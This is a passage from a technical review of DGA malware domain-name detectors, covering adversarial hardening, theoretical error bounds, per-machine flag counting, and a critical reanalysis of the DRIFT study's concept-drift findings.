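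It also means that restricting a classifier to the registrable name had not removed all its shortcuts. Explanation methods applied to ordinary names show which patterns matter for those names, but they may not show how a classifier behaves on strings unlike anything in the data, where attacks tend to search.

### The test on Siemens traffic

Hardening can make a classifier worse at its normal task, as the small drop in Peck and colleagues' retraining experiment suggested. Drichel and colleagues checked this on 373 million benign failed lookups that Siemens recorded in April 2019, 17 months after the training data ended. They compared these lookups with about 1.2 million names that 46 malware families generated for the same month. They tested each family separately because nobody knew how many would be active on a real network at once.

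| FPR | Average share caught, unhardened | Average share caught, hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 91.5% |

The hardened classifiers did slightly better, so there was no sign that hardening generally worsened performance. The researchers suggest that the altered names reduced overfitting.

An FPR of 0.1% on this traffic still means about 373,000 false alarms in a month. That figure counts lookups rather than different names, since the 2020 study found only 27 million distinct ones in that month's recording. Filtering out a few familiar names might therefore remove many alarms. The researchers do not recommend acting on a single verdict, and argue that a detector should judge a machine by many of its lookups.

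Nymaim2 was again the hardest of the 46 families to detect. The classifiers caught 10% of its names at an FPR of 0.37% and 20% at 0.82%. At the lower FPR, a company would get about 1.4 million false alarms a month. Hardening brought no clear improvement, and the family's two-word names may contain little that any training method could learn.

The tests also covered 27 families that had entered DGArchive after the training data ended. Hardening raised their average detection rate from 75.8% to 80.5% and made 21 of them easier to detect. But just over half of the average gain came from one family, Enviserv, whose detection rate rose from 33% to nearly 100%. Without Enviserv, the average gain is about 2.3 percentage points.

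The hardened classifiers still missed most names from some new families, catching 11% of Nymaim2's, 9% of Qsnatch's and 0.3% of Chaes's. The fine-tuned language model that Leyva La O and colleagues tested also missed most Qsnatch names, so that difficulty isn't limited to the Aachen classifier. A similar classifier that received whole names caught 25% of those from Chaes, again because some evidence lay outside the registrable part.

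Drichel and colleagues call the classifiers "remarkably time-robust" based on the 17-month gap, whereas Lee and colleagues found that existing classifiers lost accuracy between 2017 and 2025. The two findings are compatible because most of the 46 families were already known when training ended, and a classifier can keep recognising a family whose algorithm stays the same for as long as that family is active.

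### Why DeceptionDGA looked easy in 2020 and hard in 2024

The detectors caught more than 99.9% of DeceptionDGA's names in 2020 but only about a quarter in 2024, when the average false negative rate over all five runs was 76.6%. The names hardly differed between the two studies, and the 2024 paper does not explain the difference in detection.

We can only infer that the change in input explains the contrast, but details of the tests support this. DGArchive stored the DeceptionDGA names without endings, so the 2020 study added one to each, which made every name a registrable domain with no subdomain. The benign names in that test came from the October–November 2017 recording at Aachen, in which Drichel and Meyer later found an average of seven dots per name. A classifier could have caught nearly every DeceptionDGA name by its short length and few dots alone.

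FANCI's results fit this explanation. In Spooren and colleagues' test, the random forest received only the registrable part of each name and did little better than guessing. In 2020, FANCI received whole names, which restored the features for length and number of labels. It was then the best of the four detectors on the generator designed to fool it.

Nymaim2 provides a second comparison. In the 2020 study, B-ResNet trained on whole names from 2017 caught at least 89.7% of Nymaim2's names from April 2019, although the family wasn't in its training data. The registrable-name classifier of Drichel and Meyer caught 14.8% for the same month. The comparison isn't exact, because one classifier was trained on traffic from Siemens and the other on traffic from the university, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless B-ResNet relied heavily on the parts of the name around the two words.

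Other explanations seem weaker. The networks were of the same general type, and the 2024 classifiers had more training names. A stricter threshold is also unlikely to be the cause, because the 2023 registrable-name classifier, whose design the 2024 classifier followed, flagged about a tenth of varied benign names at its standard threshold, while the 2020 result held at an FPR of 1%. A direct test would run one classifier on the same DeceptionDGA names with and without their surroundings, but none of the three studies reports such a test.

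If the inference is right, neither result is a general detection rate for DeceptionDGA. Real networks record whole domain names, so a detector could use the clues available in 2020 if the operator had left them in place.

### Checks by other groups

All three studies come from the same university group and use traffic from the same two organisations. Repeating them on another network would therefore add a good deal, but nobody appears to have done so in print for the hardening experiments. *A systematic literature review of adversarial domain generation and defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, 2026) lists the 2024 study as one of only four, out of 32, with public code. None of the later studies it lists names the hardened classifier as its target. The three generators from 2025 were tested against older detectors such as FANCI, Bilbo and LSTMs.

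The review sets a false positive rate below 0.1% as the limit for practical use, and criticises most proposed defences for ignoring it. The Aachen group did report a result at exactly 0.1%, where its hardened classifier misses about 27% of an average malware family's names, even without any attempt at evasion.

In *RAMPAGE*, Pelayo-Benedet, Rodríguez and Gañán retrained 17 published detectors on one shared dataset in 2025, which is the closest thing to a wider replication. The most accurate detector classified 95.5% of names correctly, and the lowest false positive rate was 4.9%. The names came from popular websites and 76 malware families, so the results don't test the Aachen findings directly, but they suggest that error rates can be much higher outside a detector's original experiment.

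Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues also tried to include classifiers from a different 2024 study by the Aachen group, on adapting detectors to particular families. The code was public, but they could not reproduce the models because of technical problems.

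## Theory: what one name can reveal, and what many can

After testing CharBot, Peck and colleagues suspected that no classifier can be robust if it judges a domain name by its text alone. A standard result in statistics can settle part of this question because it applies to every possible classifier, whereas experiments can't rule out a better classifier than the ones tested.

### A limit on every classifier

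Suppose benign names are random draws from a distribution $B$, which gives each possible name $x$ a probability $B(x)$, and one family's generated names are draws from another distribution, $M$. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,B)=\max_F\,|M(F)-B(F)|=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x|M(x)-B(x)|$$

where $F$ can be any set of names, and $M(F)$ and $B(F)$ are the probabilities that a generated name and a benign name fall in it. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no names in common.

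Now let $F$ be the set of names that a classifier flags. Then $M(F)$ is its TPR and $B(F)$ its FPR, so the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most the distance. Since the FNR is one minus the TPR,

$$\text{FNR}+\text{FPR}\ \ge\ 1-\mathrm{TV}(M,B)$$

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the same bound for telling machine-written text from human text. The same mathematics applies to domain names.

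For a small example, suppose there are only four kinds of name and nothing distinguishes the names within a kind. The shares are invented.

| Kind of name | Share of generated names | Share of benign names | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 40% | 2% | 38 |
| Two unrelated words | 30% | 8% | 22 |
| Pronounceable nonsense | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| Familiar word or phrase | 10% | 60% | 50 |

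The differences add up to 120 points. Half of that is 60, so the distance is 0.6 and the two error rates must add up to at least 40%. A classifier reaches this limit by flagging the first two kinds, which gives an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10%. Flagging only random letters cuts the FPR to 2% but raises the FNR to 60%. Flagging the first three kinds cuts the FNR to 10% but raises the FPR to 40%. As *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains, moving the threshold lowers one error rate while raising the other, but doesn't change the overlap.

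The best classifier flags exactly the names that are more probable under $M$ than under $B$, which requires knowing both distributions. For a family in DGArchive, a defender can compute $M$ from the code but has to estimate $B$, which differs between networks. Real classifiers therefore usually fall short of the limit. A good test result proves that the distance is large, but a bad one may only mean that the classifier is poor.

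DeceptionDGA is an example of this. On equal numbers of benign and generated names, accuracy is $(1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})/2$. The random forest of Spooren and colleagues reached 59.9%, which alone would fit a distance of only 0.20. Their LSTM reached 85.5%, so the distance must have been at least about 0.71. The forest did badly because its features discarded most of the difference between the two sets of names.

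### Is the weakness inherent?

CharBot makes small changes to benign names, so Peck and colleagues expect its output to have almost the same statistical properties as the originals. As evidence, they plotted six features, including entropy and the typical frequency of a name's letter pairs, and CharBot's curves were much closer to those of Alexa's list than DeepDGA's were. They also argue that all large collections of benign names reflect one underlying distribution, which would explain why CharBot still evaded most detection after they replaced Alexa's list with names from real traffic.

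The retraining results show that the distributions of CharBot's and Alexa's names are not almost identical. If they were, the bound would make the weakness inherent. The retrained LSTM.MI caught 81% of CharBot's names at an FPR of 1%, so the distance between the distributions is at least about 0.8. Names can match on six features taken one at a time and still differ in how the features combine, or in something nobody plotted. At an FPR of 0.1%, a distance of 0.8 would still permit a TPR of about 80%, so the bound doesn't explain why the same classifier caught only 55% at that rate.

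An operator also needs names that nobody has registered. This limits how closely a generator can copy the distribution of registered names, because a perfect copy would produce only names that already have owners. Peck and colleagues estimate that CharBot can produce about 1.8 billion names, and every one they sampled was free. In the strict sense of the formula, its output therefore hardly overlaps with registered benign names. To exploit this fully, a classifier would have to consult a list of registrations, and it would then no longer be judging the text alone. Among failed lookups, benign and malicious names can still overlap, because a person's typing error is usually unregistered too and could be exactly the string that CharBot produces.

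Drichel and colleagues argue that an attacker with full knowledge of a network large enough to represent the benign distribution will eventually produce names that follow that distribution. A classifier ought to label those names benign, so in their view the high false-negative rates under attack overstate the practical threat.

The bound supports the first part of this. At a distance of zero, the TPR equals the FPR at every threshold, so a classifier can catch more malicious names only by flagging benign ones at the same rate. The high FNR would then not be a fault in the classifier, but it would still be a problem for the defender, because a malicious name leads to a criminal's server however benign it looks.

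Both groups therefore accept that text alone cannot expose a good enough imitation. They disagree mainly about whether hardening name-only classifiers is still worthwhile.

Most existing malware is far from the limit. Drichel and colleagues report that 37 of the 46 families active in April 2019 were detected with a TPR above 90% at an FPR of 0.73%, so each of those families is at a distance of at least 0.89 from the benign lookups. For Nymaim2, a TPR of 20% at an FPR of 0.82% proves only that the distance is at least 0.19. The true distance may be larger, but no one has published a classifier that separates Nymaim2 from benign lookups better using only the registrable name.

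### One detector for every family

The bound compares benign names with one source of generated names, but a company faces many sources at once. Metcalf and Spring (2019), in *Domain generation and blacklists*, tested 17 open-source detectors on names from about 30 malware DGAs. They summarise the detectors as good with "random" names and "Terrible with words".

Their measure is the positive likelihood ratio, the TPR divided by the FPR. Averaged over the detectors, it was 427 for Kraken, between 28 and 31 for Cryptolocker, Dyre and Murofet, and 0.78 for Suppobox. A ratio below 1 means a detector flags benign names more readily than malicious ones. One detector with a tiny FPR can greatly raise these averages, so they should be read with some caution.

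Metcalf and Spring found that no detector was best for every family, and that success on one family did not seem to carry over to another. They explain that the families use characters in such different proportions that no single distribution can represent them all, and conclude that building a general detector "does not appear to work". Their later paper, *The Ecosystem of Detection and Blocklisting of Domain Generation* (2021), judges every open-source method it tested inadequate for practical use and recommends detectors aimed at particular families.

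This empirical finding covers only the available programs, some as simple as an entropy rule, and doesn't prove that a general detector is impossible. Families can differ greatly from one another and still all differ from benign names, which is what matters for detection. The limit of a detector that covers a mixture of families depends on the distance between that mixture and the benign names. That distance can't exceed the average of the families' own distances from benign names, so a general detector may perform worse than specialised ones, but it won't necessarily fail.

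Later tests also count against the broad conclusion. When researchers withheld one family at a time, FANCI and B-ResNet still caught 96% to 97% of the withheld family's names on average. The recommendation seems much stronger for word-based families, where an analyst who has recovered the word list can recognise names that a general detector would miss.

Cebere, Flueren and colleagues (2024), in *Down to earth! Guidelines for DGA-based Malware Detection*, also criticize the field, but for other reasons. They checked 38 detection papers against nine assumptions that must hold for a detector to be practical, and found that most approaches rest on a "fragile basis". They also give advice on better experiments and deployment, so they evidently don't regard the task as hopeless.

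### When almost every name is benign

A likelihood ratio of 30 sounds high, but its value depends on how common generated names are. Metcalf and Spring imagine a server that receives requests for 10,000 different names, 334 of them from Cryptolocker. The odds that a flagged name is malicious are the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{334}{9{,}666}\times 30\approx 1.04$$

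So about half of the alerts are wrong. They put the total at about 660, which assumes that the detector catches nearly all the Cryptolocker names. Elsewhere in the slides, they explain a ratio of 3 as three correct alerts for each wrong one, but that is true only when generated and benign names are equally common.

On most networks, generated names are much rarer than one in thirty. The Aachen classifier's TPR of 10% for Nymaim2 at an FPR of 0.0037 gives a likelihood ratio of 27. On the month of Siemens traffic, that FPR would produce about 1.38 million false alarms (373 million × 0.0037), or 32 a minute. If infected machines had looked up 10,000 Nymaim2 names that month, the classifier would have flagged 1,000 of them, one for every 1,380 false alarms. Half of the alerts would be correct only if the machines had looked up 13.8 million Nymaim2 names.

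### Counting flags over many names

An infected machine usually looks up many generated names, so a detector can count flags per machine instead of acting on each one. Suppose it examines 50 names from each machine and raises an alarm at three or more flags. If the errors are independent and each name has probability $p$ of a flag, the probability of an alarm is

$$P(X\ge 3)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{50}{k}p^k(1-p)^{50-k}$$

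For a machine infected with Nymaim2, $p$ is 0.10. The probabilities of zero, one and two flags are 0.005, 0.029 and 0.078, so the probability of three or more is 0.888. For a clean machine, $p$ is 0.0037. The probabilities of zero, one and two flags are then 0.8308, 0.1543 and 0.0140, so the probability of three or more is about 0.0009.

| Flags needed among 50 names | Infected machines caught | Clean machines flagged | False alarms per 10,000 clean machines |
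|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 16.9% | 1,692 |
| 2 | 96.6% | 1.5% | 149 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 0.09% | 9 |
| 4 | 75.0% | 0.004% | 0.4 |

A classifier that catches only one malware name in ten can therefore find about 90% of infected machines. The likelihood ratio rises from 27 for one flagged name to about 1,000 for a machine with at least three flags.

The debate about AI-written text includes the same argument. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argues that as language models imitate people better, the distance shrinks and the best possible detector gets worse. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* replies that this limit applies to a single sample. Larger batches of independent samples don't help if the distance is exactly zero, but if it is above zero, the distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially as they grow.

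*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites a rule that reliable detection takes on the order of $1/\delta^2$ independent samples when the distance between the two distributions is $\delta$. The Nymaim2 figures show a distance of about 0.1, which suggests roughly 100 names. Fifty already work well here because flags are so rare on clean machines that each one is strong evidence. The rule also assumes that both distributions are known, but the distribution of benign names on a new network is not.

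The calculation also assumes that the malware generated all 50 names from the infected machine, but a real machine makes ordinary lookups too. If only 10 of the 50 names came from Nymaim2 and the rest were benign, the three-flag rule would catch about 10% of infected machines instead of 89%. The accuracy of detectors that pool lookups therefore depends on how they choose which ones to count.

### When errors are not independent

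On a clean machine, false alarms are likely to come in clusters. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (2017) gives the example of government websites, whose names are often the initials of an institution and can look generated. Someone who works with several such institutions could trigger flags every day. A misconfigured device that keeps looking up odd names would do the same.

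Clustering can change the result considerably even if the overall FPR stays at 0.0037. In an extreme case, all the false alarms might come from 1% of clean machines, with 37% of their names flagged. Nearly all of those machines would have at least three flags among 50 names, so the detector would flag about 100 in 10,000 clean machines, compared with 9 if false alarms were independent.

Errors on infected machines can cluster too. A classifier that relies on endings, as Drichel and Meyer's did with Mirai, can miss every name with a particular ending. The detector would never flag a machine that looked up only such names, however many names it counted. Machines with the same malware and seed also look up the same names, so if the classifier misses all the names on one machine, it will miss them on every other.

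Counting flags still helps when they are partly dependent on one another. *Towards Possibilities &amp; Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) describes bounds on the number of samples needed for detection, for dependent samples as well as independent ones. But how much counting helps on a particular network depends on how the flags are spread over its machines. The Aachen recordings can't show this because, to protect users' privacy, Drichel and colleagues received only the names, without a record of which machine looked up each one. They expect a system that combines many verdicts to recognise every family they tested except Chaes. That is plausible for most of the families, which have high detection rates, but for Nymaim2 it depends on how much the errors cluster, which nobody has measured on this traffic.

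## A nine-year study: where benign and malicious names meet

A detector's test results cover names from one period, but names change as businesses follow new naming fashions and malware authors write new DGAs. Researchers call this concept drift. Studies that randomly split names from one period into training and test sets can't detect it. Lee and colleagues, citing the survey by Cebere and colleagues, note that most studies of generated names split their data this way.

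Sivaguru, Choudhary and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of DGA Classifiers*, split their data by date instead. They trained on names that people and malware looked up on six days in July 2018, and tested on names from a day in August. The classifiers worked well on families that take their seed from the date, but did much worse when a family with a fixed seed switched to a new seed. The benign half of the test was easy, because 99.4% of the Alexa names from the August day had also occurred in July. On a full day of real traffic, the same classifiers flagged many names with high confidence but without good reason.

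Lee and colleagues trained a detector on domain names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on names from each year between 2020 and 2025. The detector and the paper are both called DRIFT.

### The names

The benign names come from archived copies of the Alexa and Tranco lists. Each list holds a million names at a time, but about a third of them change within a year, and the copies together contain 49.4 million different names. The malicious names come from DGArchive, which supplied 149.4 million names with dates. The data table lists 147 malware families, but other counts in the paper add up to 148. Lee and colleagues count benign names as a 148th class in one analysis, which may explain the extra family.

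They removed the endings from all names, as Drichel and Meyer had recommended. They also meant to remove the labels of hosting services such as ddns, which occur mostly in one class and would give the detector a shortcut. Some of these labels evidently remained, because one of their examples of a missed name is heehwaes.ddns.

When a name appeared in both the benign and malicious collections, the study kept it only as malicious. This avoids contradictory labels, but flagging a popular website then counts as a success if a DGA also generates its name. For word-based families, which often generate the names of existing sites, this choice makes the task slightly easier than it would be on a real network.

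### Two readings of each name

DRIFT passes every name through two transformers, one for single characters and one for fragments from a vocabulary of 30,522. Each transformer produces 256 values for every character or fragment. DRIFT then takes the maximum and the average of each value across the whole name, which gives 512 numbers per transformer whatever the name's length. A small network combines these 1,024 numbers into a verdict.

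Before DRIFT learns which names are malicious, each transformer practises three tasks that need no labels. In the first, the training program hides 15% of the pieces and the transformer has to predict them from the rest. If $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_i$ the piece at position $i$ and $\hat X$ the name with its gaps, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log P(x_i\mid \hat X)$$

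The penalty is 0.69 if the transformer gives the right piece a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01. In the second task, the program shuffles all the pieces and the transformer predicts their original order, with the same kind of penalty at every position. In the third, the program shuffles half of the names and the transformer predicts which ones were shuffled. The program adjusts the transformer to reduce the sum of the three penalties.

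The tasks teach the transformers how names are structured. They are learnable for wikipedia and largely learnable for osizi-deguq, whose consonants and vowels follow a pattern. They are nearly impossible to learn for a Conficker name such as xobxceagb, because any other order of its letters is just as plausible.

After this pre-training, Lee and colleagues trained the small final network on labelled names while keeping the transformers fixed, and then adjusted everything together. To find out what each part contributed, they also tested reduced versions on the names from 2020 to 2025:

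| Version | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Both transformers | 0.965 |
| Fragments only | 0.951 |
| Characters only | 0.939 |
| Both, without pre-training | 0.956 |

The source of the fragments mattered very little. A simpler version of the detector scored 0.954 with a vocabulary built from ordinary English text, and between 0.953 and 0.956 with vocabularies built from domain names.

Pre-training mainly reduced the number of missed names. In 2025, DRIFT missed 6.7% of malicious names with pre-training and 8.2% without it, but pre-training also raised the share of benign names flagged from 9.0% to 9.7%. The task of restoring the order does not seem worth including. A version pre-trained on only the other two tasks missed 7.0% of malicious names in 2025 and flagged 8.4% of benign ones, and its F1 score was slightly higher than the full version's. Lee and colleagues kept all three tasks because they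 consider a missed malicious name worse than a false alarm. On a network where almost every name is benign, the two-task version would probably be more useful.

### Errors from 2020 to 2025

These are DRIFT's error rates for each test year, along with two facts about the data that matter for interpreting them:

| Year | FNR | FPR | Malware families so far | Benign names in the year's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
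| 2020 | 4.0% | 3.3% | 71 | 17.6 million |
| 2021 | 4.5% | 3.1% | 77 | 14.5 million |
| 2022 | 4.5% | 3.4% | 80 | 15.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.7% | 4.0% | 81 | 4.7 million |
| 2024 | 6.6% | 8.8% | 147 | 1.9 million |
| 2025 | 6.7% | 9.7% | 147 | 2.0 million |

Both error rates rose, so the study found drift among benign names as well as malicious ones. The false-alarm rate rose more.

Even DRIFT's lowest false positive rate was about 30 times the 0.1% that Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez set as the limit for practical use. Its 98% precision over the six years was that high only because the test contained about two malicious names for every benign one. If one name in a thousand were malicious, about 99 of every 100 alerts would be false at 2025's error rates.

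Lee and colleagues trained ten other detectors on the same three years of data and also did not retrain them afterward. The table shows seven of them. Endgame is the LSTM of Woodbridge and colleagues, B-ResNet is the Aachen group's residual network, and M-ResNet + B-cos is a related network with layers meant to make its classifications easier to interpret. HMT is a transformer that reads characters, NYU is a convolutional network, and BERT and Llama 3 are language models that the researchers fine-tuned on domain names.

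| Detector | FNR 2020 | FNR 2025 | FPR 2020 | FPR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | 4.0% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| M-ResNet + B-cos | 4.3% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 10.9% |
| Endgame | 5.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% | 12.0% |
| B-ResNet | 5.7% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 10.8% |
| BERT | 5.6% | 9.1% | 2.6% | 11.8% |
| NYU | 6.8% | 10.2% | 2.5% | 7.4% |
| HMT | 6.9% | 10.3% | 2.3% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 | 19.1% | 19.3% | 19.9% | 20.0% |

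DRIFT missed the fewest malicious names in every year, though its lead over M-ResNet + B-cos was only 0.2 percentage points by 2025. NYU and HMT missed more but raised fewer false alarms. Some of that difference could come from the detectors' thresholds, and the paper doesn't compare them at equal false positive rates. As a rough comparison, the miss rate and false positive rate for 2025 add up to 16.3% for DRIFT and 17.5% for both NYU and HMT, so DRIFT seems somewhat better.

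B-ResNet's FPR also depended heavily on the choice of data. It was 0.15% in *Analyzing the Real-World Applicability of DGA Classifiers*, where the model received whole names and its benign training examples came from failed lookups. In the nine-year study, the model received names without their endings and had to separate popular websites from generated names. Its FPR in the first test year was nearly 30 times as high.

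The Llama 3 result probably doesn't reflect what the model can do. Its accuracy was 81%, while Leyva La O and colleagues got 94% from the same model. Its error rates also hardly changed over six years. In 2024, when the FPR of all the other detectors rose sharply, Llama 3's stayed at 20%. A detector that responds to the text of the names should have reacted to the same change in the data. Many of its errors may have had another cause, such as a fault in training or in converting its written answers into labels. The result is therefore weak evidence that language models are unsuited to the task or that they withstand drift.

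### One average for names, another for families

The overall detection rate gives every name equal weight. Researchers call this a micro-average. A macro-average gives every family equal weight instead. If family $f$ has $n_f$ names and the detector catches a share $\text{TPR}_f$ of them, the two averages over $K$ families are

$$\text{micro}=\frac{\sum_f n_f\,\text{TPR}_f}{\sum_f n_f},\qquad \text{macro}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_f \text{TPR}_f$$

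Suppose a detector catches 99% of a family with a million names and 35% of a family with a thousand. The micro-average is 98.9% and the macro-average is 67%.

DRIFT's figures are similar to those in this example. In the analysis by family, its micro-averaged TPR was 0.94 and its macro-averaged TPR was 0.67. DRIFT recognises the few families that generate most of the names in the collection well, but averaged across families, it missed a third of the names. The lower figure is arguably more relevant to a company that any of the families might infect, although it gives every family equal weight regardless of how common each is on real networks.

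(This analysis has 148 classes including the benign one, and the paper leaves some doubt about whether the detector had to name the right family or only recognise the name as malicious. The comparison with the reduced versions of DRIFT, which return only "benign" or "malicious", suggests the second.)

The version that used only fragments had a higher macro-average than the full detector, 0.70 against 0.67. Combining the two transformers helped on 69 of the 147 families, but on 15 families the combination did worse than either transformer alone:

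| Family | Example | Both | Fragments only | Characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkWatchman | de130b71 | 92% | 61% | 59% |
| Infy | 7c99c1b4 | 71% | 47% | 46% |
| Nymaim2 | runtime-incorrect | 24% | 2% | 2% |
| URLzone | rwmu35avqo12tqc | 55% | 92% | 74% |
| Bumblebee | cmid1s1zeiu | 41% | 84% | 66% |
| Prometei | xinchaoagcddf | 31% | 53% | 82% |

Lee and colleagues chose these rows to show the extremes. They suggest that combining the transformers better would avoid the losses, and that the results for Prometei are worse because Chinese is rare in the training data. The "xinchao" in Prometei's names looks more like the Vietnamese greeting *xin chào* than Chinese, but Vietnamese may well be just as rare.

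The language model of Leyva La O and colleagues also mostly missed URLzone and Bumblebee, though both produce random-looking strings. A random appearance is evidently not enough to make a family easy to detect.

Nymaim2 remains one of the hardest cases. DRIFT caught 24% of its names, slightly more than the 20% that the Aachen group's classifier caught, but at several times the FPR. Although the benign names differ too much for an exact comparison, DRIFT clearly did not solve the problem. Unfamiliarity with the family is unlikely to explain the low detection rate. DGArchive has Nymaim2 names for April 2019, which falls within DRIFT's training period, so the training data probably included some of them.

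DRIFT's FNR was 14.4% for families that were absent from training. Lee and colleagues compare this with three other detectors, NYU, HMT and MIT, which missed between 25.5% and 27.9%. The improvement is considerable, but these three also had the highest FNRs of any baseline except Llama 3 on malicious names in general. M-ResNet + B-cos would have been a harder comparison, since it came within 0.3 points of DRIFT in the first and last test years. The 14.4% is also a micro-average, so it may hide new families that DRIFT missed almost completely.

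### Names on the wrong side

To examine the errors, Lee and colleagues plotted 25,000 names so that names with similar internal values in DRIFT lay close together. They then picked examples from regions of the plot where benign and malicious names mixed.

The missed malicious names are mostly pronounceable. One is vutotoid, from a group that appeared after the training period in the gap between the benign and malicious names. Others, such as osizi-deguq, come from the Gazavat family and lie near the benign ginza-nagano, which joins the names of a Tokyo district and a Japanese city. Both are two short, pronounceable words joined by a hyphen. Telling them apart requires knowing that Ginza and Nagano are places and Osizi is not, which can't be learned from the letters alone. The plot also contains a less readable group, with names such as jozzdd2jhftgiht, between long random strings and long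 phrases.

The wrongly flagged benign names fall into three main groups. The first contains words from languages that are rare in the training data, such as hexieshaanxi, which means "harmonious Shaanxi" in romanised Chinese. DRIFT wrongly flagged this name, as a table of English letter pairs does, even though it was trained on more than 29 million benign names. Lee and colleagues add that long names are especially at risk.

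Acronyms also cause false alarms. The site jgpnis is for public transport in the Serbian city of Niš, and the "jgp" stands for *Javni Gradski Prevoz*. The letters look random to anyone who doesn't know the phrase.

Finally, DRIFT flagged names of only three letters, including mbm, ord and hat. The difficulty here is how little information three letters contain, rather than an unfamiliar language, since "hat" is an ordinary English word.

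These examples make the false alarms understandable, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many errors belong to each group. Chinese names, acronyms and short names all existed in 2017, so they could explain the rise in false alarms only if they made up a larger share of the later lists, and the paper has no count of their share.

### Are the two kinds of name converging?

Lee and colleagues conclude that benign and malicious names are growing more alike. On their plot, the distance between the centre of the benign names and the centre of the malicious ones fell from 86.5 for 2017–2019 to 79.2 for 2020–2022 and 76.8 for 2023–2025.

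The plot is poorly suited to this. DRIFT represents each name as 1,024 numbers, and a method called t-SNE arranges the names on a flat page. The method is designed to keep close neighbours close, but it can stretch or shrink the space between groups. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers to check how common it is to misread such plots. They warn that researchers frequently rely on the distances between clusters, which often don't match those in the original data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that strongly and barely separated data can produce exactly the same plot, so a reader can't infer the strength of the separation from the plot alone.

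Measuring the 1,024 numbers directly would avoid this problem, but the training period would still not be fairly comparable with later ones. DRIFT learned to push the two classes apart using names from 2017–2019, and almost any network separates its training examples better than new ones. The largest fall, from 86.5 to 79.2, is between the training period and the first period after it, so it would probably have appeared even if names had not changed. Only the 3% fall from 79.2 to 76.8 is between two periods outside the training data.

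The error rates show that benign and malicious names were still far apart in 2025, but not whether they had moved closer since 2020. For any classifier, the distance between the two distributions is at least one minus the sum of its error rates. DRIFT's results put that distance at no less than 0.93 in 2020 and no less than 0.84 in 2025. The lower minimum doesn't mean the distance shrank, because an old detector may simply be making poor use of the differences that exist.

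If benign and malicious names had converged, a detector trained on recent names should struggle too. In a preliminary experiment, Lee and colleagues trained MIT, NYU and HMT on three million names from a single year and tested them on names from that year and each later one. The detectors trained on names from 2023 began with relatively low error rates. This suggests that detectors trained on that year's names could still separate them easily, which fits drift better than convergence.

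### The jump in 2024

Most of the deterioration happened between 2023 and 2024, when DRIFT's FNR rose by 1.9 percentage points and its FPR by 4.8, about 70% and 75% of their total increases over the six test years. Between 2020 and 2023, each had risen by only 0.7 points. Naming habits and malware design would have to change very abruptly to produce this jump, which is a reason to check whether the data changed.

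On the malicious side, DGArchive's apparent update in 2024 added 66 families, none of which DRIFT had trained on. No families were added in 2025, and the false negative rate (FNR) hardly changed. The error rate therefore followed changes in the archive more closely than time. The new families could account for the increase in missed names, since DRIFT missed about 440,000 more in 2024 than in 2023, and the 2024 data contained about a million more names. But the paper doesn't give the 2024 error rate without the new families, which would test this explanation.

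The additions are still malware, and missing their names is still a failure, but the jump doesn't show that detectors suddenly became less effective in 2024.

New malware families can't explain the false alarms, which depend only on benign names. The set of benign names changed even more, from 15.6 million for 2022 to only 1.9 million for 2024. Tranco's *Methodology* suggests a likely reason. From January 2018, Alexa based each day's list on a single day of visits, and Alexa itself considered ranks below 100,000 statistically meaningless. The lower ranks therefore changed constantly, and a researcher who collected many copies of the list would have gathered millions of little-visited sites. That source was lost when Alexa stopped publishing the list, in August 2023 according to Tranco.

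Tranco's list changed at the same time. Le Pochat, Van Goethem and colleagues report in *A Research-Oriented Top Sites Ranking Hardened Against Manipulation* that on 1 August 2023 the default version replaced Alexa with rankings from Google's Chrome browser and from Cloudflare, a company that runs a large DNS service. Cloudflare ranks names by how many people's devices look them up. Its list includes names that serve machines and that nobody needs to type or remember, and some of these may well look generated.

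So 2024 was the first full year in which the benign names came from a different mixture of sources. This change would raise every detector's FPR, and the FPR did rise for all of them except Llama 3, roughly doubling in most cases. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the rise to creative branding and new services. Both explanations could be partly right, but the timing favours the change of sources. A test on a single ranking that kept the same method throughout would help to separate the two explanations.

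Lee and colleagues describe the test names as strictly newer than the training period. But their overall precision and recall match the yearly error rates, to all six printed decimals, only if each year's test included every name in that year's data, old or new. On that basis, 10.2 million of the 17.6 million benign names for 2020 (58%) had already appeared between 2017 and 2019, and DRIFT had trained on nearly all of the data from those years.

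The FPR of 3.3% for 2020 therefore partly measures how well DRIFT memorized its training examples. If it made no mistakes on the familiar names, its FPR on the new ones was 7.8%. The true FPR on new names probably lies between 3.3% and 7.8%, and the upper figure is not far below the 8.8% of 2024. Some of the apparent drift in benign names could therefore just reflect familiar names dropping off the lists. Malicious names are less affected, because only about 7% of those for 2020 had occurred before.

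This makes the study easier to reconcile with that of Drichel and colleagues, whose classifiers continued to perform well over 17 months. DRIFT's error rates were also nearly flat for its first four test years. The methods also differ. Drichel and colleagues reported detection rates at fixed FPRs on the new traffic, which in effect adjusts the threshold to that traffic. Lee and colleagues apparently kept the threshold set in training, as a company would if it installed a detector and never adjusted it, so any change in the benign names shows up as false alarms.

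### Retraining

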